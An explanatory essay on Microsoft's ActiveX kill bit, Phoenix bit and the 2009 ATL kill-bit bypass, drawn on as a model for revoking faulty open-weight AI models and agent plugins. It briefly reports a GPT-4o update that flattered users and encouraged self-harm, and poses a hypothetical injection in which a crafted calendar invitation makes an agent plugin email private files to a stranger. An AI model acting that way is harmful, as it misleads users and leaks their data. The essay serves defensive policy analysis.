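# The ActiveX kill bit as a model for withdrawing harmful AI models and plugins

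## What ActiveX controls, AI models and AI plugins are, and how copies spread

An ActiveX control is a piece of Windows software that a web page could load and run inside Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser. Many companies and individuals published controls, and a control stayed on the computer after the first visit, where later pages could use it. When a control proved dangerous, Microsoft could not delete every copy, so it shipped a list of controls that the browser must refuse to load. Each control on the list had a Windows registry entry called the kill bit.

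Companies that release AI models or add-ons for AI systems face a related difficulty, because people find faults in them after release, when copies may already be on machines the publisher has never seen. How much of Microsoft's approach can help depends on who holds the copies and who writes the program that runs them. Both differ between a model on its developer's servers, a plugin inside an AI agent and a model that anyone can download.

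### ActiveX controls

Microsoft brought ActiveX to the web with Internet Explorer 3.0 in August 1996. As Microsoft (1996) noted in a press release that April, ActiveX controls were formerly called OLE controls, and programmers already used them as ready-made parts for ordinary Windows software. Web pages could now call them too, so a site could play sound or animation that plain pages of the time could not. In August, Microsoft (1996) reported more than a million downloads of the browser in its first week and more than 1,000 controls available to web developers.

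A web page loaded a control with a short piece of HTML containing the control's CLSID, the unique number by which Windows identifies a component, and usually an address from which the browser could download the control. According to *How Internet Component Download Works*, a Microsoft guide for developers, the browser then looked for the CLSID in the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings. If the CLSID was missing or the installed file was out of date, the browser fetched a package from the address in the page, unpacked it, followed the installation instructions inside and recorded the control in the registry.

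After that, the control was available to everyone who used the computer and to other websites. Cohen and Franco (2006) warned developers in *ActiveX Security*, a Microsoft guide to writing safer controls, that any site with a control's CLSID could try to use it. Another site might therefore operate a control that a company had written only for its own pages.

Besides being downloaded, ActiveX controls came with Windows, new computers and other programs, so few owners can have known which ones they had. In *Vulnerability Detection in ActiveX Controls through Automated Fuzz Testing*, Dormann and Plakosh examined a standard Windows XP machine in 2008 and counted 2,701 components of the type that ActiveX controls are built on. Of these, 375 were marked to let web pages operate them or feed them data. One popular CD-burning program added another 1,053 components, but only four were marked this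 way.

This was risky because ActiveX controls had no sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the user's files and the rest of the system. Java applets, the main rival technology, ran in a sandbox, but ActiveX controls ran directly on the machine, usually with all the permissions of the logged-in user. Johns (1996) told fellow developers in *Signing and Marking ActiveX Controls* that downloaded controls "can do anything—including things that would damage your system". Johns worked for Microsoft and meant this partly as a recommendation, since a control could do useful work that an applet could not.

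### What a signature proved

Microsoft relied on identifying a program's publisher instead of running the program in a sandbox. In August 1996 it launched a code-signing system called Authenticode with VeriSign, a company that sold digital certificates (Microsoft, 1996). Code signing attaches cryptographic proof to a program of who published it and that nobody has altered it since.

Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996) explains the procedure. A publisher obtains a certificate from a certificate authority such as VeriSign, which checks the publisher's identity. The publisher runs the finished code through a hash function, which reduces a file to a short digest of fixed length, and encrypts the digest with a private key that nobody else holds. The publisher distributes the encrypted digest and the certificate with the code. On the user's computer, Windows decrypts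 the digest with the matching public key, computes a new digest from the code, and compares the two. If they differ, either someone has changed the code or the keys do not belong together, and the browser warns the user.

Individuals paid $20 a year for a certificate and companies paid $400. VeriSign checked a company's identity and credit rating, but not what the code did.

In June 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer from the Seattle area, posted a control called Exploder to demonstrate the gap. It waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on machines that supported it, switched off the power. By late August he had signed it with a valid VeriSign certificate. Microsoft conceded in *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) that Authenticode does not check software for bugs or malicious intent, but argued that publishers would take more care with their code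 if they had to put their names to it.

That argument has some merit, though signing protects people mostly after the event. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, an extract from Garfinkel and Spafford's 1997 book on web security, recounts how VeriSign eventually revoked McLain's certificate. This had little effect at first because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check with VeriSign whether a certificate was still good. Version 3.0.1, released soon afterwards, added that check. Another passage of the same book compares code signing to an audit trail that lets a victim "decide who to sue", and adds that a hostile control, once running, might erase the trail.

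In August 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, brought twenty experts together to study ActiveX. According to its report, *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), very few openly malicious controls existed. The experts worried much more about honest controls with flaws, which an attacker's web page could use in ways their developers never imagined. A signature offers no protection against these flaws, because it correctly identifies a publisher who has made a mistake.

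A signature can even help an attacker. It stays valid on a flawed version of a control after the publisher has discovered the flaw, so an attacker can offer that version to people who trust the publisher's name. Casper Dik, writing from a Sun Microsystems address, argued to a Microsoft employee on the Bugtraq security mailing list that one signed control with a programming error was enough to cause a serious problem, and that the publisher would then have to revoke the signature (Dik, 1997).

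Even that would have left installed copies alone because, as Johns explained, the browser checked a control's signature only when first installing it, not when later using it. Revoking a certificate could therefore stop some new installations. To stop a control already on the machine, the browser needed a separate check when loading it, which the kill bit provided.

### Models, fine-tunes and plugins

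An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set during training. Anyone who has the weights and some ordinary software can run the model, though the largest models also need expensive hardware. The weights are stored as files, and people can copy them like any other file.

A hosted model's weights stay on servers the developer has chosen. Users send requests over a network and receive the model's output, but never hold a copy of the model. The developer can replace the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

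An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run, change and pass on. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering the files, but there is no reliable way to stop people using or sharing the copies they have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. This admission is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

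A cloud company may also download an open-weight model and run it for paying customers. The customers hold no copy, but the cloud company does, and the original developer cannot switch that copy off.

A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further on selected data, for example to improve its legal writing or its command of a particular language. It is one kind of derivative, the general term for a model made from another. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model holds the resulting weights and can publish them under a new name. Some developers of hosted models let customers fine-tune them through an online service, but the developer normally keeps the new weights.

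An AI agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending email, and a plugin is an add-on that gives the agent a new ability. Some plugins, known as skills, are folders of instructions and scripts that the agent reads when a task calls for them. Others are tool servers, programs that the agent contacts to fetch data or carry out an operation. A skill is usually stored where the agent runs, often on the user's own computer. A tool server may run there too, or it may run on its publisher's machines, in which case the user has only an address and a few settings. The publisher can then repair it, remove it or change what it does without the user installing anything.

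Of these, the locally installed plugin most resembles an ActiveX control. One party writes it and another party's program runs it, often with the user's permissions.

### When a fault appears after release

Publishers of ActiveX controls, open-weight models and locally installed plugins do not control the machines that hold the copies, and a faulty copy keeps working after a warning. Hosted models largely avoid this problem because their developers decide what the servers run.

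Microsoft could block ActiveX controls with the kill bit, without holding the copies, because it alone wrote the browser that acted as their host (the program that loads and runs a component) and could send updates to it. For plugins, the company that makes the agent is in a similar position. No company has that position for open-weight models, because anyone can write or modify the software that runs them, and a user whose program refuses to run a model can switch to one that will.

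Withdrawal is the general word for taking a released product wholly or partly out of use, and it can mean quite different things in practice. Suppose 10,000 people have installed a plugin that lets an agent manage their calendars, and a researcher discovers that a specially worded invitation makes the plugin email private files to a stranger.

The store that offers the plugin can remove its page, which is called delisting. Nobody new can then get the plugin from that store, but all 10,000 installed copies keep working and still have the flaw.

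The developer can also publish a corrected version. This repair protects the people who install it. With ActiveX, a web page could specify a newer version of a control, which prompted the browser to fetch it, but the user had to visit such a page first. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the developers who have built on the model choose to adopt it. Repair also doesn't stop an attacker who has kept the old version from offering it to new victims.

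Revocation means telling hosts to stop running copies they already have. In the example, the company behind the agent would send every agent an instruction to refuse the faulty version. The files would stay on disk, but the agent would no longer load them. People who depended on the plugin would lose it without warning, which is a good reason to have the corrected version ready the same day.

### The parts of a revocation system

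A host must recognise something to refuse it, so a revocation system needs a name for each thing it blocks. ActiveX used the CLSID. Such a name is useful only while it stays attached to the dangerous thing, and anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model can call it whatever they like.

A host can run everything except the items named on a blocklist, or run only the items named on an allowlist. A blocklist disrupts fewer people, but somebody has to discover each dangerous item before it can be added.

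The host must then consult the list, a step that failed in 2001. VeriSign had issued two certificates to a person who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft. It revoked both and added them to its public revocation list. But the certificates did not state where that list was, as Microsoft explained in a support article, so no browser could find it. Microsoft had to send out an update that put a copy of the list on each computer, along with a component to read it.

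People who lose a working product will look for ways around the block unless they get a replacement. They may need less of this kind of protection if the host's default settings are strict. Internet Explorer 3.0 already refused unsigned controls unless the user relaxed that setting, and later versions were stricter.

Finally, some authority has to decide what goes on the list. In the Exploder case, the decision took several weeks of argument. McLain said he was exposing a flaw in the technology. Microsoft and VeriSign called his control an attack and said he had broken the pledge publishers made not to sign malicious code. According to O'Reilly, VeriSign had never revoked a certificate without its holder's permission before. Who should decide is even less settled for AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy on open-weight models in Europe, the United States, China and Britain, found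 no commonly adopted standard even for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

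## How the kill bit blocked a control

Internet Explorer checked the Windows registry for a kill bit every time a page tried to load an ActiveX control, so Microsoft could block a control by adding a few lines to the registry.

### The check before loading

When a web page contained the CLSID of a control already on the computer, Internet Explorer searched the registry's ActiveX Compatibility section for a key (a kind of folder for settings) named after that CLSID. If it found one, it read a number there called Compatibility Flags, which determined how it would treat the control.

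Microsoft's *Managing ActiveX Control Loading*, a guide for developers, uses an invented control from a company called Contoso as its example. This entry blocks it:

```
[HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE\SOFTWARE\Microsoft\Internet Explorer\ActiveX Compatibility\{6072039A-3606-44F9-BAF7-A23CADA3A2AA}]
"Compatibility Flags"=dword:00000400
```

The first line gives the location, ending in the control's CLSID. The second sets the flags to 400 in hexadecimal (base 16). Each flag is one binary digit of this number, and 400 switches on the one that means "do not load", which Microsoft named COMPAT_EVIL_DONT_LOAD. A user could save the two lines in a file, under a standard header, and apply them by double-clicking it.

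Other flags had other purposes, so a control could have an entry under ActiveX Compatibility and still load. One flag, 00800000, exempted a control from a safety check that Microsoft added to the browser in 2005. To block a control with that flag and keep the exemption, an administrator had to add the kill bit, 00000400, to the existing value and enter 00800400. Entering 00000400 alone would also have blocked the control, but would have erased the exemption, which somebody might need if they later lifted the block.

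The kill bit overrode any assurance from the control's developer. Developers could mark a control "safe for scripting", promising that no web page could do harm by operating it. They could also write a function, IObjectSafety, to tell the browser which uses were safe. The developer chose what the function tested for, and the CERT Coordination Center gave the example of a control that would run only on Tuesdays.

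The browser had to start a control before it could call this function. Microsoft explained in the second part of *The Kill-Bit FAQ* that Internet Explorer used to load any registered component that had no kill bit, and checked its safety markings only when a page tried to use it. This was dangerous because attackers could exploit flaws in some components while those components were starting. The 2005 update moved the safety check earlier, but only the kill bit prevented a component from starting at all.

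Accounts differ on whether a user could override the kill bit. Microsoft's *How to stop an ActiveX control from running in Internet Explorer*, in a version last reviewed in 2006, states that a blocked control could still run if the user had allowed pages to operate controls not marked as safe. The CERT Coordination Center wrote in 2000 that no security zone setting in the browser could override the kill bit, and *The Kill-Bit FAQ* mentions no exception either. All three agree that the block held under the browser's default settings.

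### Why repairing the control was not enough

Repairing a control left attackers a way back in, because the faulty version kept its valid signature.

In *IE 5 security vulnerabilities*, posted to the NTBugtraq security mailing list in March, Garcia Cuartango (1999) reported that a malicious page could use the DHTML Edit control, an editing tool that Microsoft supplied with Internet Explorer 5, to read the user's clipboard and submit forms on other websites. He argued that the hole "could exist forever" even if Microsoft repaired the control, because Microsoft had signed the faulty version. People offered that version would see only that it came from Microsoft, and most would accept it.

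Three years later a second researcher confirmed that this worked. In *Digitally signing buggy ActiveX components (version 2.0)*, Guninski (2002) used a web page to install an old signed control from the original release of Office XP on a machine that already had Microsoft's patch. An attack that the patch had stopped then worked again.

Internet Explorer could do little to prevent this. As Microsoft explained in the first part of *The Kill-Bit FAQ*, a page could combine any CLSID with any download address, and the browser could not tell which control a package contained until it had installed it. Users usually saw a dialog with the publisher's name, but the dialog had a box for always trusting that publisher, and anyone who had ticked it might get the old version without being asked.

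After a kill bit was set, an attacker could still reinstall the old control, but Internet Explorer would not load it because it had the blocked CLSID. Microsoft added that a developer might not need a kill bit for a control that had never appeared in a signed package, since a web page could not reintroduce it in the same way.

### The Phoenix bit

The repaired control normally had the same CLSID as the faulty one, so a kill bit would block both. The developer could give the repaired control a new CLSID, but every web page that contained the old CLSID would stop working until somebody edited it.

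This difficulty prevented Microsoft from using the kill bit against a serious flaw in November 2002. The flaw was in Microsoft Data Access Components, database software present on almost every Windows computer, and it let a malicious web page run any code the attacker chose. Microsoft (2002) repaired the control involved but did not set a kill bit, because many web pages and other companies' programs had its CLSID written into them. It admitted that an attacker might silently reinstall the old version. The simplest precaution it could offer people worried about this was to remove every company, including Microsoft, from the browser's list of trusted publishers. The CERT Coordination Center pointed out in its own notice that the faulty control could also be installed on a patched computer that had never had it.

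Microsoft said it was developing a technology that would let it set the kill bit without anyone having to rewrite their pages. The Phoenix bit, named after the bird that rises from its own ashes, made this possible. Microsoft introduced it in a service pack for Internet Explorer 6 and, according to *The Kill-Bit FAQ*, extended it to versions 5.01 and 5.5 in 2003. It consisted of one more line in the control's registry entry. For the Contoso control, the line would be:

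```
"AlternateCLSID"="{B2D04A22-25BF-494F-81BF-791B7358F895}"
```

When a page contained the old CLSID, Internet Explorer found the kill bit, read the alternative CLSID below it and loaded the repaired control instead. The page's author did not have to change anything. If the repaired control was also faulty, Microsoft could block it and add a redirect to a third. The browser followed up to ten redirects in a row, but only from controls that had a kill bit.

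Programs that did not recognise the Phoenix bit would still look for the old CLSID, so Microsoft advised developers whose controls also ran outside the browser to make the repaired version available under both CLSIDs. Microsoft's *VB6 and security in the Kill-Bit world* warned that the redirect could still cause licensing problems in applications that would otherwise have ignored the kill bit. Windows also had a broader redirect called TreatAs, which applied to every program that used a component.

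A redirect helped only if the new control did not have the same fault. The new control might still have it if the faulty code was in a separate file that both versions could load.

### Where the block applied

The kill bit left the control's files on the computer. People could still download and install a control after Microsoft had blocked it, and it would work normally in any program that did not check for kill bits.

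Internet Explorer made the check on all websites, including those the user had listed as trusted. Microsoft Office made it for controls embedded in documents, and other programs normally made it if they displayed web pages with MSHTML, Internet Explorer's engine. Programs that loaded controls another way needed their own check. Microsoft advised their developers to add one, or something at least as strict, such as an allowlist, if untrusted data could operate the controls. Developers did not have to follow this advice, and users could not easily tell which ones had.

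Some programs checked the kill bit only in certain situations. HTML Applications, which are Windows programs written in the language of web pages, checked it when the control appeared in the page's HTML but not when a script started the control. Microsoft added this exception to *The Kill-Bit FAQ* in March 2009 after a reader reported it.

Microsoft also gave the hypothetical example of a control with a small built-in web server that mishandles certain requests. A kill bit keeps the control out of the browser, but any other program that runs the control exposes the computer to the same attack. Microsoft therefore told developers to publish a repair as well as a kill bit.

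On 64-bit Windows, the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of Internet Explorer read different parts of the registry. The 64-bit browser used the location in the Contoso example, and the 32-bit browser used a similar one under a key called Wow6432Node. An administrator who made the entry in only one place could leave the control unblocked in the other browser. Microsoft added this detail in March 2009 too, about a year after it first published the FAQ, so some earlier readers may well have made the mistake.

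A kill bit could block too much as well as too little. In August 2008 Microsoft planned a kill bit for a control that could leak email addresses, and nobody seemed to need the behaviour that caused the leak. In testing, the kill bit partly broke Remote Assistance, a Windows program that lets one person help another over a network, so Microsoft restricted the control to specific applications instead.

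### Other ways to block a control

Internet Explorer could also refuse to download or install signed files whose hashes were on a block list. Unlike the kill bit, this list could distinguish a faulty version of a control from a repaired one with the same CLSID. But each hash identified one exact file, so blocking twenty faulty versions would require twenty entries. An attacker couldn't easily evade the list by altering a file, because that would invalidate its signature. A more serious weakness was that the list applied only to downloads and installations, so it did not affect a faulty control already on the computer.

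In the 2002 case, revoking the publisher's certificate would have invalidated all the controls Microsoft had signed with it, and would not have stopped installed copies of the faulty one. The moderator of NTBugtraq, who signed his messages "Russ", had asked in 1999 whether anyone should have faith in Authenticode if Microsoft would not use certificate revocation against a faulty control of its own. Microsoft's later explanation was reasonable, because the fault lay in the control and not in the certificate, but it also largely confirmed his suspicion that Authenticode had no good way to withdraw a single product.

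Administrators could be stricter and let the browser run only controls on an approved list. This would block every unapproved control, including harmless ones and ones with faults that nobody had discovered yet. The CERT Coordination Center's experts thought it an excellent solution for people willing to do the extra work. However, the list identified controls by CLSID, so approving a control also approved any older, faulty version with the same CLSID. On Windows 95 and 98, users could also edit the list themselves.

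Windows XP Service Pack 2 added a menu that let individual users switch off particular controls. The menu was much easier to use than the registry, but Microsoft warned that some programs that checked for the kill bit might not apply the menu's settings.

In 2011 Microsoft extended the kill bit to binary behaviors, another kind of component that web pages could use. Chu, an engineer at Microsoft's security response centre, explained that the company needed to block an old animation feature that only Internet Explorer 6 still supported. The new entry was in the same place as an ordinary kill bit but had the value 04000400.

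### How the entries reached computers

Microsoft had some form of the kill bit by March 1999. The day after Garcia Cuartango complained that nobody could revoke the signature on the DHTML Edit control, Harry Goodwin of Microsoft replied that the company could release a file that would block a control by changing a bit in the registry. Russ objected that this would protect only people who ran the file.

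Microsoft does not seem to have used the kill bit straight away. In April 1999 it released a repaired DHTML Edit control, with a bulletin that does not mention a kill bit (Microsoft, 1999). A May bulletin (Microsoft, 1999) describes a patch that deleted another faulty control, left over from earlier versions of the browser.

The earliest known patch to set a kill bit came out on 31 August 1999. It dealt with two controls that were wrongly marked "safe for scripting" (Microsoft, 1999). The patch removed the mark from the first, scriptlet.typelib, so that the browser would ask the user before loading it. The second, Eyedog, was part of diagnostic software in Windows and also had a flaw that let a web page attack the computer. For Eyedog, the patch set what Microsoft's bulletin calls the "so-called 'kill bit'", which suggests that the name was already in use.

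At first people had to download the Eyedog patch from a Microsoft file server. In the emailed announcement, Microsoft (1999) promised to offer it through Windows Update, its online update service, from around 7 September. Windows Update was itself an ActiveX control, and people had to remember to visit it. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center was still urging them to do so regularly.

Users could set a kill bit themselves if they knew the control's CLSID. Schulman (1999) published instructions on 9 September in *How can I stop IE from running an ActiveX Control?*, but knew of no way to identify a control except to remove all the others and install the one to be blocked. Ramsbottom (2000) posted a complete entry for one Microsoft control to the Bugtraq mailing list in *Microsoft signed software can be install software without pro mpting users*, and noted that deleting the entry would reverse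 the block. Microsoft (2005) also encouraged customers to set the kill bit themselves while it investigated reports of a faulty control, and gave them the two CLSIDs.

Few people were likely to edit the registry by hand, however, and a mistake there could force them to reinstall Windows. Automatic updates were a better way to set kill bits. An update that Microsoft (2009) released in June contained only registry changes. It blocked one of Microsoft's own controls and, at their owners' request, controls from eBay, Hewlett-Packard and the gambling software company Microgaming. Microsoft advised everyone to install the update, even people who had none of these controls, because the kill bits would also block any that were installed later. Companies could distribute the same registry entries across their networks with Group Policy, the Windows system for managing many computers at once.

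Updates could still arrive late. The Register (2008) looked at four controls from other companies that Microsoft had blocked between April and August that year, including one from Yahoo's music player and one from Logitech's desktop software. In each case, the developer had released its own patch months before Microsoft set the kill bit. During those months, an attacker could still try to give the old signed version to people who had installed the patch.

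As recently as January 2026, Microsoft recommended a kill bit as a workaround for a flaw in Office. The kill bit blocked Shell.Explorer.1, a component that an attacker could embed in a document. 0patch (2026), which makes patches for older versions of Office, included the same block in its own patch. It acknowledged that this might also prevent other uses of the component, but found it hard to imagine a legitimate use in an Office document.

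According to Orca Security, this entry went under a separate registry key for Office and again had the value 400. Microsoft protected Office 2021 and later through a change to its online service, so users only had to restart their Office programs. Users of Office 2016 or 2019 had to install an update, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Microsoft Office* advised. Attackers were reportedly already using the flaw at the time.

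## How the kill bit was bypassed and what it missed

In July 2009 Microsoft set kill bits to stop criminals exploiting a flaw in one of its controls. Within two weeks, three researchers had shown that a web page could load the blocked control anyway. They used a fault in code that Microsoft had supplied to other developers, who had built it into their own controls.

### The attacks on the video control

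The flaw was in the Microsoft Video control, part of the software that Windows Media Center used to record and play television. A malicious web page could exploit the flaw to run any code with the user's permissions. Ryan Smith and Alex Wheeler, then at IBM's security division, had reported it in early spring 2008, according to a post on the Microsoft security response centre's blog, *Questions about Timing and Microsoft Security Advisory 972890* (Reavey, 2009).

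Microsoft found that the file behind the control, msvidctl.dll, contained 45 controls with separate CLSIDs, and that more than one of them was vulnerable. None of the 45 had a known use in web pages, so the company decided to block them all. Reavey argued that blocking them needed more testing than correcting a line of code. If the update had broken a major application, customers would have refused to install it, while attackers could have studied it to learn about the flaw.

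Attackers found the flaw before Microsoft had finished dealing with it. On 6 July 2009, *0-day in Microsoft DirectShow (msvidctl.dll) used in drive-by attacks* (Hall, 2009) passed on a report from the security company CSIS that thousands of newly compromised websites were attacking their visitors. Several Chinese websites had also published the attack code.

Microsoft had no update ready, so it asked customers to set the 45 kill bits themselves. They could edit the registry or run a small program called Fix It, which made the changes for them. *Microsoft Security Advisory 972890 Released* (Budd, 2009) recommended setting the kill bits even to Windows Vista users, whose browser already restricted the control.

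On 14 July Microsoft sent out the same kill bits through automatic updates, in bulletin MS09-032. The update changed only the registry and did not repair the control. In the bulletin, Microsoft (2009) assured customers that a control with a kill bit "can never be loaded, even when it is fully installed".

About sixteen months had passed since the first report. In *Was Microsoft Slow to Patch Video ActiveX Vulnerability?*, Prince (2009) put that question to one of the researchers who had found the flaw, who declined to criticise the company. Testing alone hardly explains the delay, because no web page needed these controls. But an early block might have led attackers to the wider fault behind the flaw. Three days after Microsoft's first warning, Flake (2009) explained in *Poking around MSVIDCTL.DLL* how he and Dennis Elser had already traced the error to a code library that many other programs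 used.

### How a permitted control loaded a blocked one

In late July Ryan Smith, who had moved to the security company iDefense, posted a short video to advertise a talk he was to give with Mark Dowd and David Dewey of IBM at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. According to The Register's *New attack resurrects previously patched security bugs*, the video showed Internet Explorer loading one of the controls that Microsoft had blocked that month. The attack then opened Windows Calculator to prove, harmlessly, that an attacker could run programs on the machine.

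Internet Explorer checked for a kill bit when a web page tried to load a control, but it did not monitor the control after loading it. The control could then load other components directly through Windows, which did not check for kill bits. To bypass a kill bit, an attacker therefore needed a permitted control that would load whatever component a web page named.

Many permitted controls could unintentionally load blocked ones because of the way they restored saved settings. A web page could give a control a stream of data containing its settings, such as the channel number and country code for a television tuner. The control's developer was supposed to specify the data type of each setting, but Microsoft's older programming tools let the developer leave the type open, in which case the control read it from the stream. An attacker could then write a stream in which one setting was a whole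 component, identified by the CLSID of a blocked control. The permitted control would load that component, and the browser would never check its CLSID.

In *No Loitering*, Dewey and Traynor (2011) call this transitive trust, meaning that a program that trusts a component also trusts everything that component loads. iDefense (2009) warned that a page could also use the flaw to load any ActiveX control without alerting users, who then had no chance to refuse.

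The bypass was valuable to attackers because many blocked controls were still on the machine with their faults unfixed. In Internet News' *Black Hat* (2009), Dewey said the team had counted slightly over 100 controls that Microsoft had blocked without completely fixing. Deleting them was often impractical because, as Dewey and Traynor explain, one file could contain several components, some of which other programs needed, and a control that was dangerous in a browser might work properly elsewhere.

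Microsoft released two emergency updates on 28 July, the day before the talk. According to The Register, Microsoft had issued only eight emergency patches since adopting a monthly schedule in October 2003. One of the two updates, MS09-034, changed Internet Explorer to detect and block the dangerous sequence of steps when a control read its saved settings. This protection covered every control loaded in the browser, including those from other companies, without relying on a list of CLSIDs.

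The same update contained a stricter measure that prevented controls from reading saved settings this way at all. Microsoft called it a "heavy hammer" and left it off by default because many legitimate controls would have stopped working. The milder measure seems to have been enough to stop the demonstration, since Dewey said his browser had updated itself before the talk and "it broke my demo".

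But the update protected only Internet Explorer. Dewey and Traynor later found that the same kind of attack worked through almost every commonly installed Windows program that loaded such components. They reported this privately to Microsoft, which then released another update, MS10-036. Microsoft Office had a separate weakness. It disabled controls with a kill bit by default, but it prompted users and let them choose to load the controls anyway.

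Dewey and Traynor's solution was a prototype called COMBlocker, which checked every component against a single list, regardless of which program or component was loading it. Each check took about half a millisecond. If one plugin could start another, an AI agent would need a similar check on every plugin, because checking only the first would leave the same gap.

### A fault in code that other companies had copied

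The error came from the Active Template Library (ATL), ready-made code for building Windows components. Microsoft had distributed it to developers since 1997. Each control built with ATL contained its own compiled copy of parts of the library.

The kill bit could not block ATL, because the library had no CLSID. It could block the controls built with ATL, but each had a different CLSID, and someone first had to identify the faulty ones. Smith, Dowd and Dewey wrote in a guest post on Microsoft's security blog that finding these was difficult even with specialist software for analysing code. They defended Microsoft's handling of the case partly because Microsoft had to trace companies that might have used the code, explain the problem to each and help them test their controls.

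ATL had several errors. The July attacks on the video control used one in a private version that only Microsoft's developers had. Flake traced it to a single extra "&" in the source code, which made the control write incoming data over a small variable and the memory next to it, instead of into the space it had set aside. The error that allowed the kill bit bypass was in the public version, which other companies had been using.

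Flake searched the Windows folder on his own XP machine for a byte sequence typical of the first error. He found it in msvidctl.dll and four other files, including parts of Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player. He admitted that the search was crude and could produce false alarms and misses. Still, it supported his judgement that the kill bits Microsoft had recommended on 6 July were "clearly insufficient", since there were probably other ways to reach the same faulty code.

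The second emergency update, MS09-035, gave developers a corrected version of ATL, but installing it did not fix controls they had already published. Microsoft's *Active Template Library Security Update for Developers* told them to check their source code to see whether a web page could supply the control's settings and whether the control had left the type of any setting open. If so, they had to specify the types, rebuild the control and distribute the new version. A control that needed to load other components could include an allowlist of CLSIDs.

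The kill bit was useful only after that. Microsoft advised developers to block the old control and use a Phoenix bit to redirect web pages to the rebuilt one. Developers who saw no reason for the control to run in Internet Explorer could block it without a replacement.

It is hard to know how many companies did the work. The CERT Coordination Center's public record of the case, *ActiveX controls built with Microsoft ATL fail to properly handle initialization data* (2009), covered 70 organisations. It listed nine as affected, including Adobe, Cisco and Sun, and four as unaffected. Nearly all the others were still listed as "Unknown" when the center last revised the page in February 2010, almost seven months after the updates. Some of these organisations may never have used the faulty code, but their customers had no easy way to find out.

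Microsoft also needed several months to deal with its own products. Microsoft (2009) lists updates for Windows components in August and for Office in October. The company had more control over Windows Live Messenger, its chat program, because people had to sign in to Microsoft's servers to use it. It prompted them to upgrade when they signed in and warned that it might refuse to connect those who declined. It also temporarily removed a Hotmail feature for attaching photos to emails.

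Fine-tuned AI models may pose a problem similar to ATL's. A fault in one open-weight model can persist in many models made from it, and blocking the original would not block those models.

### A skipped check and an old file

The browser's own check had failed before. In June 2005 the CERT Coordination Center told Microsoft that a specially written web page could make Internet Explorer skip the kill bit check. Will Dormann, who found the flaw, described it the following January in *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not honor ActiveX kill bit* (2006). Attackers could again use any control that Microsoft had disabled only with a kill bit, so the danger depended on which of those controls were installed on a computer.

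This fault was simpler to repair than the ATL one because the error was in Internet Explorer itself. Microsoft corrected it in a browser update, MS05-054, and no other company had to change its controls. People who could not install the update could switch off ActiveX for internet sites or use another browser.

A block could also fail even when the browser worked correctly, if the faulty code was in a separate file. In the third part of *The Kill-Bit FAQ*, Microsoft gives the example of a control, AX.1, that relies on faulty code in a file, DLL.1. The developer releases a repaired file, DLL.2, and a new control, AX.2, with a new CLSID. A kill bit and a Phoenix bit then redirect web pages from AX.1 to AX.2.

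Suppose the old DLL.1 later gets back onto the computer and Windows registers it again. AX.2 may then use DLL.1 instead of the repaired file, which would bring back the flaw. The kill bit on AX.1 still works, but it doesn't help because the browser is loading AX.2, which Microsoft has approved as the replacement. Microsoft advised making the new control check the file's version before using it.

### CERT's survey of downloaded controls

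All these cases began with a control that somebody already knew was faulty. Dormann and his colleague Dan Plakosh built Dranzer to estimate how many other faulty controls there might be. The program tested controls automatically by giving them malformed data.

For their 2008 paper, Dormann and Plakosh wanted controls that people had downloaded. They found them in reports from HijackThis, a program that listed the add-ons and settings affecting a user's browser. People with computer trouble often posted these reports on web forums to ask for help, and the reports included the address each control had come from. The researchers used these addresses to collect 5,956 controls, which they installed on a virtual machine without an internet connection.

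Of these, 3,097 were marked safe for web pages to operate or supply with data. Dranzer tested them with very simple input, such as a string of about 10,000 letter x's where a control expected text, or −1 where it expected a whole number. The results were:

| Result | Controls | Share of those marked safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed | 1,779 | 57% |
| Stopped responding | 613 | 20% |
| Crashed | 705 | 23% |

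Attackers cannot exploit every crash. Dormann and Plakosh looked for signs that a crash might be exploitable, such as a control trying to read from a memory address made up of the x's they had sent it. They judged 284 of the 705 crashes likely to be exploitable, which is about one in eleven of the controls that their developers had marked safe.

The sample was not random and may overrepresent bad controls, because people who post HijackThis reports often have spyware or other unwanted software. But the tests could find only the simplest programming errors. They could not detect a control that worked as its developer intended but let any web page do something dangerous, such as download and run a file.

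They would probably have missed the ATL fault too. Michael Howard of Microsoft, quoted in eWeek, admitted that the company's own automated tests had not found the error behind the video attacks, because only a specially constructed stream of data would trigger it. The survey probably understates how many controls an attacker could have used.

By the time the center released Dranzer to the public in April 2009, it had tested more than 22,000 controls from more than 5,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *CERT releases Dranzer, a new tool to reduce ActiveX vulnerabilities*. More than 3,000 of the controls had defects, and more than 700 of the defects appeared to be exploitable.

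### What blocking controls one by one could achieve

Dewey and Traynor counted about 600 CLSIDs on the kill bit list more than a decade after Microsoft began using the kill bit. The video control alone accounted for 45 of them, so there were fewer separate faults than entries. Dranzer had found more than 700 apparently exploitable defects with basic tests. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that Microsoft had little chance of listing every dangerous control before an attacker found one.

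Adding entries faster would have helped only partly, because developers could keep publishing new controls with the same mistakes. Testing before release dealt with this better. The center had several software companies try Dranzer during development, and they fixed many flaws before releasing their controls.

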